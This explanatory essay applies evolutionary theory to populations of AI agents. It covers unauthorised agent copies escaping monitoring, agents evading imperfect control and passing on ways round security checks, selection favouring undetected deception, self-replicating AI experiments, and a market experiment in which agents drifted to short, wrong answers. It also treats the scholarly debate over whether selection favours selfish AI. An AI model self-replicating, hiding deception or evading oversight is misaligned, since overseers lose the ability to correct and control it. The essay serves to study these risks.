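Here n is the number of partners. A type grows only if it has more than 500 partners. If each type starts with 1,000 agents, the total rises from 2,000 to about 127,600 in 15 generations, while 1,000 agents of one type alone fall to 13. If each type starts with 250, both shrink by at least 10% per generation. Help between types can therefore create a critical population size for the pair, even if neither type has one of its own.

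These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a matrix for real agents. They show that testing each type separately cannot rule out that the mixture will grow, but they do not show how often such partnerships occur.

### Sources and sinks

A type of agent that sustains itself can keep a shrinking type going by helping it, but if both types are shrinking, help in only one direction can't make them grow. In ecology, a source is a habitat where a population more than replaces itself, and a sink is one where it would die out without newcomers. Cadotte applies this idea to authorised agents that occasionally produce unauthorised ones.

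Suppose a company runs a constant 10,000 authorised agents and that 1% of them produce an unauthorised copy in each generation. Monitoring removes unauthorised copies fast enough that each leaves 0.5 successors on average. Every unauthorised line soon dies out, but 100 new ones start in every generation, so the number of unauthorised agents settles at 100/(1 − 0.5) = 200.

Halving the number of successors per agent to 0.25 would reduce the population from 200 to 133, whereas halving the rate of new escapes would reduce it to 100. Even if unauthorised agents left no successors, each generation would still contain the 100 newly escaped agents.

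If the authorised population grows, the unauthorised one grows with it. At 10% growth per generation, the unauthorised agents settle at about 1.7% of the authorised ones. After 50 generations there would be 1.17 million authorised agents and nearly 20,000 unauthorised ones, even though each unauthorised agent leaves only half a successor on average. An investigator who followed individual escaped agents would miss this growth, because containment would work in each case.

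A population can persist even without a source. *Global stability of an age-structured population model on several temporally variable patches* gives the example of migratory birds, whose two habitats can both be sinks. One has too little food for breeding and the other has high winter mortality, yet the birds survive by moving between them. Cadotte proves a more extreme version for agents, in which alternating between two sets of rules doubles a population every generation, although either set alone would wipe it out. Suppose that under one set, only agents on network A can reproduce, and each sets up two successors on network B and then shuts down. Under the other set, the networks' roles are reversed. If the rules never change, all the agents end up on the network where they can't reproduce, but if the rules alternate in step with the moves, the agents are always on the network where they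 can.

### Hawks and doves

Interaction can also make a drive less successful as it spreads. The standard example is the hawk and dove game, from 1970s work on animal conflict. Two individuals compete for a resource. A hawk fights for it, while a dove backs down from a hawk and shares with another dove.

For agents, the resource might be a block of idle processors, and a fight might consist of two agents shutting down each other's jobs. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) uses a value of 3 for the resource and a loss of 10 for a fight, which we can treat as successors gained and lost per hundred agents. Two hawks split both the value and the loss, so each gets (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5.

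| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −3.5 | 3 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1.5 |

If hawks are 10% of the population, their average payoff is 2.35 and the doves' is 1.35, so hawks spread. If hawks are half the population, the averages are −0.25 and 0.75, so hawks decline. The two do equally well when hawks are 30%, and selection returns the population to that share from either side. More generally, suppose a resource is worth V, the loser of a fight loses C, and hawks are a share x of the population. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) gives the hawks' advantage as (V − Cx)/2, which is zero when x equals V/C.

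At that point every agent averages 1.05, compared with 1.5 in a population of only doves. Selection raises a population's average fitness when fitnesses are fixed, but here it has lowered the average by making fights more common.

Removing hawks lowers their share only temporarily. If somebody deletes half of them, the remaining hawks do better than doves, so their share climbs back to 30%. Changing the stakes has a lasting effect. Tripling the loss from a fight to 30 reduces the hawks' share to 10%. If the resource becomes worth more than the loss from a fight, hawks take over completely.

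The balance also depends on what determines how many successors an agent leaves. *Insuperable strategies* points out that a hawk never does worse than its opponent in a single encounter. If a developer compared agents in pairs and copied the winner of each pair, doves would never gain and hawks would take over, however much damage the fights did. The stable share of 30% requires the number of successors to depend on an agent's total gains rather than on whether it beats its opponents. This is a concrete case of Hammond and colleagues' worry that choosing agents by relative performance will favour aggression.

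A 30% share of fighting can mean that 30% of the agents always fight or that every agent fights 30% of the time. In the first case an owner could find and remove the aggressive agents, at least for a while, but in the second all the agents are equally aggressive. The replicator equation does not distinguish between the two cases. Biologists long expected large populations to end up in the second state, but *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) shows that this is not certain. Nunn and colleagues studied a game with a stable share of 50% and three types of agent: permanent hawks, which always fight, permanent doves, which never do, and agents that choose at random. By their formula, if the three types start out equally common, the random choosers take over only about half the time, no matter how large the population is. Otherwise a mixture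 of permanent hawks and doves remains. But if new types keep appearing, Nunn and colleagues expect the random choosers to win eventually, because they can invade such a mixture far more easily than it can invade them.

Experiments with language models suggest that aggression doesn't always have the payoffs of the hawk and dove game, in which each type does better when it is rare. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) simulated selection among aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies that language models had written for a repeated social dilemma. In a mostly aggressive population, aggression was the best response, so the rare types did badly. When being common is an advantage, selection drives the population to one extreme or the other, and the starting mix can determine which.

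Newer models more often produced cooperative outcomes. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt ended in cooperation more often than in either alternative. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied the replicator equation to three types of agent, one of them deceptive, and in one game one of the other two spread from almost any starting mix. In all of these studies, the researchers chose the games that set the payoffs. Nobody has measured the payoffs on a real network, which would determine whether gatherers there settle at a fixed share of the population, take over or die out.

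### When variety stabilises a population

Hawks and doves keep each other in check, which suggests that mixed populations might generally be more stable than uniform ones. Ecologists believed something similar about species until the 1970s, when Robert May challenged the idea, as *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) recounts. May supposed that each species, if nothing else affected it, would return to its usual numbers after a disturbance at a rate d. May then added random effects of species on one another. With S species, a share L of pairs that interact, and effects of typical size σ, disturbances die out only if

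$$\sigma\sqrt{SL} < d$$

If d is 1, a tenth of the pairs interact and the typical effect is 0.2, the limit is 250 species. Doubling the typical effect reduces the limit to 62.

The limit also depends on the kind of interaction. A formula in *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) implies that the limit would rise from 250 to 1,000 if the two effects in each pair had a correlation of −0.5, as when one partner gains what the other loses. It would fall to 111 if the correlation were +0.5, as when partners tend to both help or both harm each other. Gatherers and copiers that support each other are an example of this second, less stable kind.

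*Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024) reports that later work has mostly moved May's limit without removing it. But *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) shows that more variety makes some random systems more stable, even without special structure. In any case, a population with three types of agent is far below limits like these. May's result would matter more on a network where hundreds of differently customised agents affect one another. Even there, instability only means that small disturbances grow, which could lead to some types vanishing rather than the population growing rapidly.

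Diversity often steadies a community's total number of individuals even when it does not steady the numbers of each species. *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics* attributes this to species having good and bad years at different times. If four equally common types each fluctuate by 20%, their total fluctuates by only 10% when they vary independently, but by 20% when they rise and fall together. *Response diversity is a major driver of temporal stability* found in simulated food webs that totals were steadier when species' fluctuations were out of step, and *Portfolio Effects and Synchrony in Coral Communities* cites substantial evidence for the same pattern.

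Different drives may not give agents this protection. A task finisher and a gatherer that run on the same language model and cloud service will both stop when that service fails, so they count as one type for this purpose. A steady total is also not always desirable, since it makes unauthorised agents harder to get rid of.

Shared failures can create variety. Suppose agents can run on either of two cloud services, and in each generation one of the services deletes every agent on it. The first service is safe 70% of the time, and each surviving agent leaves two successors. Agents on the first service leave more successors on average, but a type that runs only there disappears the first time the service deletes its agents. Lo and Zhao prove that the best long-run division matches the odds, with 70% of a type's agents on the first service and 30% on the second. A type divided this way grows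 by about 8.6% per generation in the long run. A type split evenly only keeps its numbers level, and one split 90 to 10 shrinks by about 7% per generation.

A companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), applies this reasoning to agents that either help people to their own detriment or use all their resources to reproduce. Copies of one model can all fail at once, and people may prefer to restart those that have helped them. A lineage then does best with a mixture of the two behaviours, because its helpful agents improve its chance of being restarted. The mixture lasts only as long as people can tell which agents have helped and the agents can't easily restart themselves.

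A mix of drives can also be stable and leave everyone worse off. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) models agents that differ only in their attitude to risk. Each agent repeatedly chooses between a bold action and a safe one and then meets a random partner. If both chose the bold action, they get 4 each, and if both chose the safe one, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, the agent that chose the bold action gets 0 and the other gets 3. Everyone would be best off if all agents chose the bold action.

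An agent values an uncertain payoff Z at $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln E[e^{\beta Z}]$, which gives more weight to good outcomes if β is positive and to bad ones if β is negative. In the example, 30% of the agents seek risk (β = 2) and choose the bold action whenever more than about 2% of the population do. The other 70% avoid risk (β = −0.5) and choose it only when more than about 88% do. When only the risk-seeking agents choose the bold action, neither group has a reason to switch. The average payoff is then 1.97, slightly less than the 2 that everyone would get if all chose the safe action and less than half what they would get if all chose the bold one.

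The split is also hard to undo. In a population of 100 where everyone chooses the safe action, three agents choosing the bold action by mistake are enough to lead to the split. From the split, it takes 28 mistakes to return to everyone choosing the safe action and 58 to reach everyone choosing the bold one. Making a few agents bolder can therefore backfire. If all 100 agents start out neutral towards risk and a planner turns 20 of them into risk-seekers, the population tends to end up in a split with an average payoff of 1.92. Turning 34 of them into risk-seekers leads everyone to choose the bold action, with a payoff of 4.

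Mohammadi and colleagues let agents change their actions but not their attitudes, and the result depends on this. In the 30 to 70 split, the average payoff is 1.2 for risk-seekers and 2.3 for risk-avoiders. If these payoffs determined how many successors agents left, selection would gradually remove the risk-seekers until everyone played safe. The population would still earn half of what it could have.

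## The argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI, and its critics

The models so far predict that whatever leaves more successors becomes common, but not which drives those successors will have. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the successors will be selfish. He defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no understanding of what it is doing when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

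The argument runs as follows.

1. Developers compete. Companies and armed forces that let AI make more decisions, with less checking, gain on those that hold back.
2. Agents vary. There will be many of them, and users will adapt them to different jobs and set them different limits.
3. Whatever spreads is retained in later versions, because people and agents build new systems by copying, modifying or imitating successful old ones.
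4. Some versions spread faster than others, and in this kind of contest the selfish ones have an advantage.
5. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

Variation and retention are easy to accept. Even a company that trains a new model from scratch retains part of the old one if it reuses its data and design. It is much harder to show that selfishness is an advantage. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it, and expects the second to do better because it has more options. But this holds only while the gains from undetected offences exceed the penalties, just as hawks take over only when the prize is worth more than the loss from a fight. A more convincing example is an agent so involved in a company's daily operations that people keep it because switching it off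 would be a nuisance, while they delete agents that are easier to remove.

Hendrycks also considers whether selection might favour kindness instead. Animals help their relatives, and they help others who can return the favour. He doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI systems that surpass them at everything. Such systems would need little from people, and helping relatives would mean helping other AI systems.

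The broad definition of selfishness weakens the argument. Hendrycks writes that an AI which automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, also counts AI systems as selfish when they help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable ones. By that standard, word processors were selfish when they replaced typists. Such a broad definition makes the prediction more likely to be true, but less informative about whether agents will hoard resources or resist shutdown. The strength of the claim also varies. In the 2023 paper, evolutionary forces "could" make influential agents selfish, whereas Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, calls some misalignment "inevitable given natural selection".

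### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, make a more conditional case in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think several lines of current work are leading to such systems, including programs that breed better prompts or models, learning rules that improve themselves, and agents that reward or deploy themselves.

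They introduced the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Where nobody controls copying, they expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation by default, because a system only has to spread, and taking from others is often an easy way to do so. Their evidence comes from biology and from evolving programs such as those in Tierra, which competed for memory and processing time. These behaviours don't require intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals.

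The theory does not support the claim that natural selection will favour selfish AI "by default". In the hawk and dove game, 70% of the population can stay peaceful even though nobody chooses which agents to copy. Parasites may well appear in most ecosystems, but they do not necessarily take over.

Two features of software would speed the process up. First, an agent can pass on what it has learned, which animals can't do through their genes. If an agent finds a way round a security check and writes it down, its successors start with the trick. Second, agents could design improvements instead of waiting for lucky mutations.

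Attempts at control could make matters worse. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and the three authors expect any imperfect control over AI reproduction to select for agents that evade it. For example, suppose every surviving agent sets up three successors, and defenders remove 90% of the ordinary ones but only 50% of a rare evasive type. Each generation, the ordinary type shrinks by 70% while the evasive type grows by 50%. Starting from 10,000 ordinary agents and 10 evasive ones, after five generations there are 24 and 76. The total population has fallen by 99%, which could look like success, but about three quarters of the remaining agents are evasive and their number is still growing.

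If the defenders had removed 70% of the evasive agents instead, that type would also have shrunk, to 0.9 times its size each generation. Imperfect control can therefore be enough, provided it keeps even the most evasive type, including types that have not appeared yet, below an average of one successor per agent. That standard is demanding, but less so than the paper's.

They want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and want it to be "absolute and complete". They would also treat variants of models as genetic material and change selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. They point out in another context that anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model whose weights are public. This makes central control difficult, because no authority can recall files that people have already downloaded.

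### Dogs, and a shift in meaning

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks uses this minimal definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

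They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral once it escapes that control. This is nearly the same as the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. By this criterion, AI was still domesticated when they wrote. People decided which systems to build, keep and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. People also had reasons to reject systems that seemed deceitful or hungry for power.

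This objection defeats the claim that selection by itself makes AI selfish, but Boudry and Friederich caution that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Some people breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Their argument shifts attention from natural selection to what the people selecting AI systems want and whether they get it.

### A market that selected for wrong answers

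In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each mistake. In another, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for each token (roughly a word fragment) they wrote.

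When an agent went bankrupt, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt. Neither the agents nor the model was given the rules or any feedback. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy across ten runs went from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes and to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. Surviving prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator".

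Accuracy fell because selection for brevity also favoured agents that made more errors. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, with a correlation of 0.82. The rewriting itself did not cause the fall, since accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in a third version of the experiment, which removed agents at random. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance.

Pilgrim and colleagues controlled all the copying, so this was a domesticated population, but it still acquired a trait that nobody had asked for. The agents gave short, wrong answers that used few resources. Selecting for one trait can bring others with it. A customer who checked the sums would have noticed the errors, so the result applies mainly to work that people can't or don't check. These answers were selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but the agents did not start hoarding or resisting deletion, which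 is the kind of behaviour that makes his conclusion alarming.

### What the two sides disagree about

Boudry replied to *Evolvable AI* in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and then condensed that essay into a letter, which PNAS published in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in the same journal with *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded again in *What Does AI Want?* Some of their disagreements are about facts, some about words and one about what to do under uncertainty.

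Whether more capable AI systems are harder to control is an empirical question. Müller and colleagues say that farmers bred animals for traits like milk or fur, which don't affect control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which does. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He is right that skill does not bring a drive for dominance, but a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent with a browser and a bank account can do damage in pursuing an ordinary task. Müller and colleagues' contrast with animals is also too simple, since breeders selected dogs for obedience, which directly affects control. Control of AI depends on whether developers can keep selecting for obedience as successfully as they select for skill. Boudry cites improving scores on alignment tests as a sign that they can.

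Müller and colleagues think those tests can miss the failures that matter most, because people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and a rare catastrophic failure may never show up. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million tasks. Boudry largely concedes the point, but replies that breeders have always relied on what they could observe, since they knew nothing about genes. A breeder who misses a rare defect usually gets one defective dog, but if an AI agent's rare failure is to set up an unauthorised copy, one failure may be enough to start a lasting population. With an average of 1.2 successors per agent, as in the earlier example, a single escaped agent has a 31% chance of founding a line that never dies out.

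They also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Müller and colleagues note that even if companies select for docility, platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry compares this to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and he suggests that such varied tastes make it less likely that one selfish type will dominate. His argument is reassuring only if the breeders' pressures are independent, but nearly everyone who runs agents pays for tokens, so thousands of separate decisions could favour the same traits, as in the simulated market. When such choices do harm, Boudry reasonably blames human motives, as with tobacco companies that designed addictive cigarettes, but assigning blame this way doesn't reduce the harm.

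The disagreement about deception is partly about what the word means. Müller and colleagues believe that deceptive agents could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire new abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry replies that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a language model that produces deceptive text is continuing a story and gains nothing from it. A person who believes the text is misled either way. Boudry also claims that laboratories retrain models when they find deception, so deception reduces a model's fitness. This holds only for deception that they detect, and rejecting only the models they catch will favour the ones they miss, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this reasoning for feral AI but does not apply it to laboratories.

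Boudry and Friederich anticipated something like this objection. They reply that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Their reply works against the idea that an agent knowingly pretends to comply with its breeders, but not against blind selection, under which whatever escapes notice survives, whether or not the agent meant to hide it.

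Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as evidence of how close an ecosystem scenario is. It keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write new versions of them and tests the results. Boudry rightly objects that people set the tests and that none of the agents reproduces in the wild. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but it removes an obstacle to uncontrolled evolution. Boudry's second essay does not discuss these experiments, although his reassurance depends on people's control over copying.

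If agents did escape, Boudry expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades. But he and Friederich observe that most computer viruses have no source of variation, so past success against them is weak evidence about opponents that evolve. Boudry also mentions in a footnote that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AI would be different because it would face well-behaved AI on our side. He may be right, but safety would then depend on the defenders staying ahead.

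The remaining disagreement is about how to act when nobody knows the odds. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, and say that when experts consider the collapse of society possible, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst. Boudry replies that caution can also cause deaths. His examples include opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels, and the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, which Covid itself caused far more often. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would do little harm, because few people have a legitimate use for these agents. Absolute central control over all copying would be more disruptive, since companies start thousands of agents for ordinary work. The version of the principle that Müller and colleagues quote calls for "cost-effective measures", so it does not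 allow them to ignore such drawbacks.

### What agents would pass on

How well the analogy with evolution holds depends on what is copied. Computers copy weights almost perfectly, so new types have to come from retraining or from merging models. But an agent or a person can rewrite a prompt in seconds, and a script can then start a new agent with it. The code around the model can change just as quickly, and an agent's notes can change while it works.

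AI therefore has no single generation time. Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. This is conceivable for prompts and notes, but not for large models that take weeks or months to train.

Selection may not need many generations. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed while the population turned over only two and a half times, at about two agents per round. The market that fined mistakes replaced fewer than 20 agents in all, less than one full turnover. Change came quickly because the model could already work carefully or carelessly, and the prompts only had to bring out one habit or the other. Boudry expects selfish drives to require thousands or even millions of rounds of blind selection, which may be true of drives built from nothing. But he also says that language models imitate the deceit in the human writing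 they learn from, so selection among prompts would have plenty of bad habits to work with from the start.

Selection did not need exact copying either, because enough of a prompt's meaning survived rewriting for selection to act on it. The model rewrote the whole prompt for every new agent, yet in eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent at the end descended from a single original agent.

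Boudry and Friederich argue that AI evolution is less Darwinian than this because developers borrow ideas from each other, which tangles the lines of descent. Borrowing does have that effect, but it doesn't protect anyone from selfish AI. Bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, and if agents could share a useful trick, it would spread to systems that hadn't inherited it.

A more fundamental difference is that AI systems could design their own descendants, whereas biological evolution relies on random mutation. Harris (2026) models such systems in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Boudry and Friederich infer that self-improving AI would not evolve blindly, because it would plan its own changes. But it would plan them to meet whatever standard it was using. Lo and Zhao warn that if a standard is mistaken, faster adaptation moves a system more quickly towards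 whatever that standard rewards, without correcting the mistake.

Today's leading models may not reproduce at all. In the 2026 paper *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey describes them as persisting and changing through updates without leaving offspring, a process closer to learning than to Darwinian evolution. Hendrycks would count the updates as retention and say that selection still applies. The disagreement matters less for agents, since a company that starts 10,000 of them from one template is clearly making copies.

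### Measuring evolvability

Regulators can't act on the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem unless they can tell which one they are looking at. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess five properties of an agent together with the software around it:

- whether it can start new instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later instances
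- whether anything changes them, such as rewriting, retraining or merging
- whether rewards, sales, engagement or survival favour some variants
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud services, robots or other parts of the outside world.

The simulated market had persistence, variation and selection, and a script did the copying. But its agents could only submit numbers, so they posed no danger. Rana and Singh's own example is Continual Harness, a system in which one agent rewrites its prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. It has persistence and variation, but it is not yet a population because it has only one agent.

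Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and model variants, so that an investigator could trace a bad trait to its source. They would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and require developers to sign variants digitally so that those variants can be revoked.

None of the rules they call thresholds contains a number. One natural candidate is the average number of successors that an agent leaves without anyone's approval. If it is below 1, the unauthorised population persists only through new escapes. For a mixed population, the equivalent is the growth factor of the whole group. Both could be estimated for agents whose developers keep ancestry records, but escaped agents would presumably leave no such records, which is a serious gap.

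*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends tracking how much of a population exceeds a risk limit and how unsafe behaviour spreads, as well as tracking individual lines of descent. It also distinguishes the rate of harmful incidents per task from their total number. If the rate halves while the number of tasks grows tenfold, there are five times as many incidents.

### People and AI as one unit of selection

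Both sides of this debate treat humans and AI as separate parties that might compete. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers whether they could instead merge into one unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Complex cells began this way when two free-living microbes joined, and the partners' descendants now reproduce together.

For selection to act on person-AI pairs, the pairs would have to differ, leave offspring pairs and pass on their features. Rainey suggests that a social rule could bring this about. If everyone had to carry an AI device, and each child received one with algorithms copied from their parents' devices, families whose devices helped them raise more children would leave more such pairs. Over many generations, person and device would come to depend on each other.

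Rainey supports the principle with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green cells of one species into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used samples from the others to start new ones. When they chose which communities to keep at random, the green cells, which grow slightly faster, took over everywhere. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix, both colours remained after 35 rounds. Selection among groups overcame the advantage of the faster cells within each group.

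The same idea could apply to the example cluster of finishers, gatherers and copiers. An owner who ran many clusters, and restarted each from a sample of the clusters with the fewest copiers, might keep the number of copiers low even though they multiply faster within every cluster. This is still breeding, and it works only while the owner controls the restarts and copiers can't move between clusters.

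Rainey returned to the subject with Michael Hochberg in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). His 2026 paper distinguishes three possibilities. AI could remain a lasting influence on human evolution without reproducing, it could reproduce and enter partnerships with people, or parents could pass it on to their children. Only the last two could produce a new unit of selection.

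A merger would not necessarily be good for people. Selection would favour pairs that leave more descendants, whether or not the human half was happy or free, and Rainey worries about malevolent manipulation. Timing is another obstacle, because an AI that can copy itself every hour can go through about 219,000 generations in the 25 years that a human generation takes. The partners' interests would stay aligned only if the AI could not spread except through the pair's descendants. Rainey's example of a lineage that broke away is a contagious cancer of dogs, whose cells descend from a single animal and now pass from dog to dog as a separate population.

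## What evolving computer programs have done

Most of the evidence in the debate about selfish AI comes from biology, but researchers have also observed evolution in software. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes by building them, have run populations of small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, some for thousands of generations.

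### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known of these systems, Tierra, at the University of Delaware. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray placed one program in it, 80 instructions long, which does nothing except copy itself:

1. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end and works out its length.
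2. It obtains a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It starts the copy running as a separate program, then begins another.

The simulator gives each program a small slice of processor time in turn. It also introduces errors, flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When memory is 80% full, with about 375 programs, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, and programs whose instructions fail move forward, so old and faulty programs are usually deleted first.

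A program in Tierra can write only to its own memory and the block it is filling, but it can read and run code anywhere. This rule let parasites evolve. Programs find their own routines by searching for marker patterns, and a single flipped bit in instruction 42 makes the copy routine's marker match the marker for the program's end. A program with this error measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lacks the copy routine and can't reproduce on its own. But the offspring's search for the missing routine continues into neighbouring memory, and if an intact program lies within a few hundred instructions, the offspring uses that program's routine to copy itself. Because it is shorter, it copies itself faster than its host does.

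Further types followed over about a billion executed instructions:

| Type | Length | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself unaided |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copy routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | The 45-instruction parasite soon dies out around it |
| Second parasite | 51 | Reproduces in spite of the resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Takes over the processor time of parasites that use its code |
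| Social program | 61 | Reproduces only beside similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and intercepts control as it passes |

When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copy routine, the hyper-parasite's code overwrote the location and length stored in the parasite's processor, which from then on produced hyper-parasites. This drove the parasites extinct and left similar programs side by side. Programs could then save space by relying on their neighbours, and cheaters could exploit that reliance.

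According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Ray had expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite Tierra in arguing that parasites appear by default. Tierra supports that claim, but its parasites did not take over. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray's fuller account, describes what happened with mutation switched off. Parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce, then most parasites failed to find a copy routine within reach, and the hosts recovered. Parasites also preserved variety. Without a parasite, only 8 of 20 host types of different lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When Ray added one, 16 types remained, including the parasite.

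Ray also split the ancestor by hand into two programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, that could reproduce together but not alone. This is a working example of the earlier calculation, in which gatherers and copiers die out separately but grow together. Ray did not know whether such pairs ever evolve without help.

### Why nobody had to build in a drive to copy

Ray wrote a copying routine, but no goal, no reward for copying and no rule for choosing the best programs. Good copiers spread anyway, because after the reaper had deleted the originals, only programs that had left working copies were still represented. After a few generations, almost everything in memory descended from good copiers. These programs have a drive to copy themselves, although nothing in them represents copying as a goal.

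Ray writes that evolving programs "invent their own fitness functions", because what counts as success comes to depend on the other programs. But the experimenter's settings still matter a great deal. When every program got an equal slice of computing time, short programs had the advantage, and some shrank to 22 instructions and copied themselves in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. When Ray made the slices proportional to length, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions eventually dominated. Even in an ecosystem scenario, whoever allocates computing time influences what evolves.

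### Avida, where researchers set the rewards

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993 to use that influence deliberately. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that programs in Avida earn extra processor time by performing tasks that researchers choose, such as adding two numbers, which lets them copy themselves faster. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes the standard set-up, in which up to 3,600 programs live on a grid and each new one overwrites a neighbour of its parent. The ancestor has 100 instructions but needs only about 15 of them to copy itself. The other 85 do nothing, so errors in them are harmless and occasionally useful.

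Lenski, Ofria and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* that populations given these rewards often evolved complex logic functions. The populations built these functions from simpler ones, provided that the simpler ones also earned rewards.

Avida falls between a breeder scenario and an ecosystem scenario because researchers decide which behaviors are rewarded but don't choose which programs reproduce. A company that lets a script start more copies of its most profitable agents is in a similar position. A familiar weakness of this method is that selection follows the rules as written, including any mistakes. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami recalls leaving an early version running overnight and finding in the morning that a bug had sent evolution down a strange path.

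Researchers have also studied parasites in Avida. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a parasite infects a host by performing one of the same logic functions, then takes some of the host's processor time. But *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* notes that free-living programs in Avida cannot turn into parasites. Avida experiments can therefore show how parasites affect a population, but they don't add to the evidence from Tierra that parasites arise on their own.

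### Copying from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a program designed to copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started instead with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. They repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and there was no reward. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

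Self-copying programs took over about as often without random mutation, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that such programs arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Another experiment used the instructions of a real processor, the Z80. The first copiers to spread moved a couple of bytes at a time. Copiers that used the chip's block-copy instruction then replaced them.

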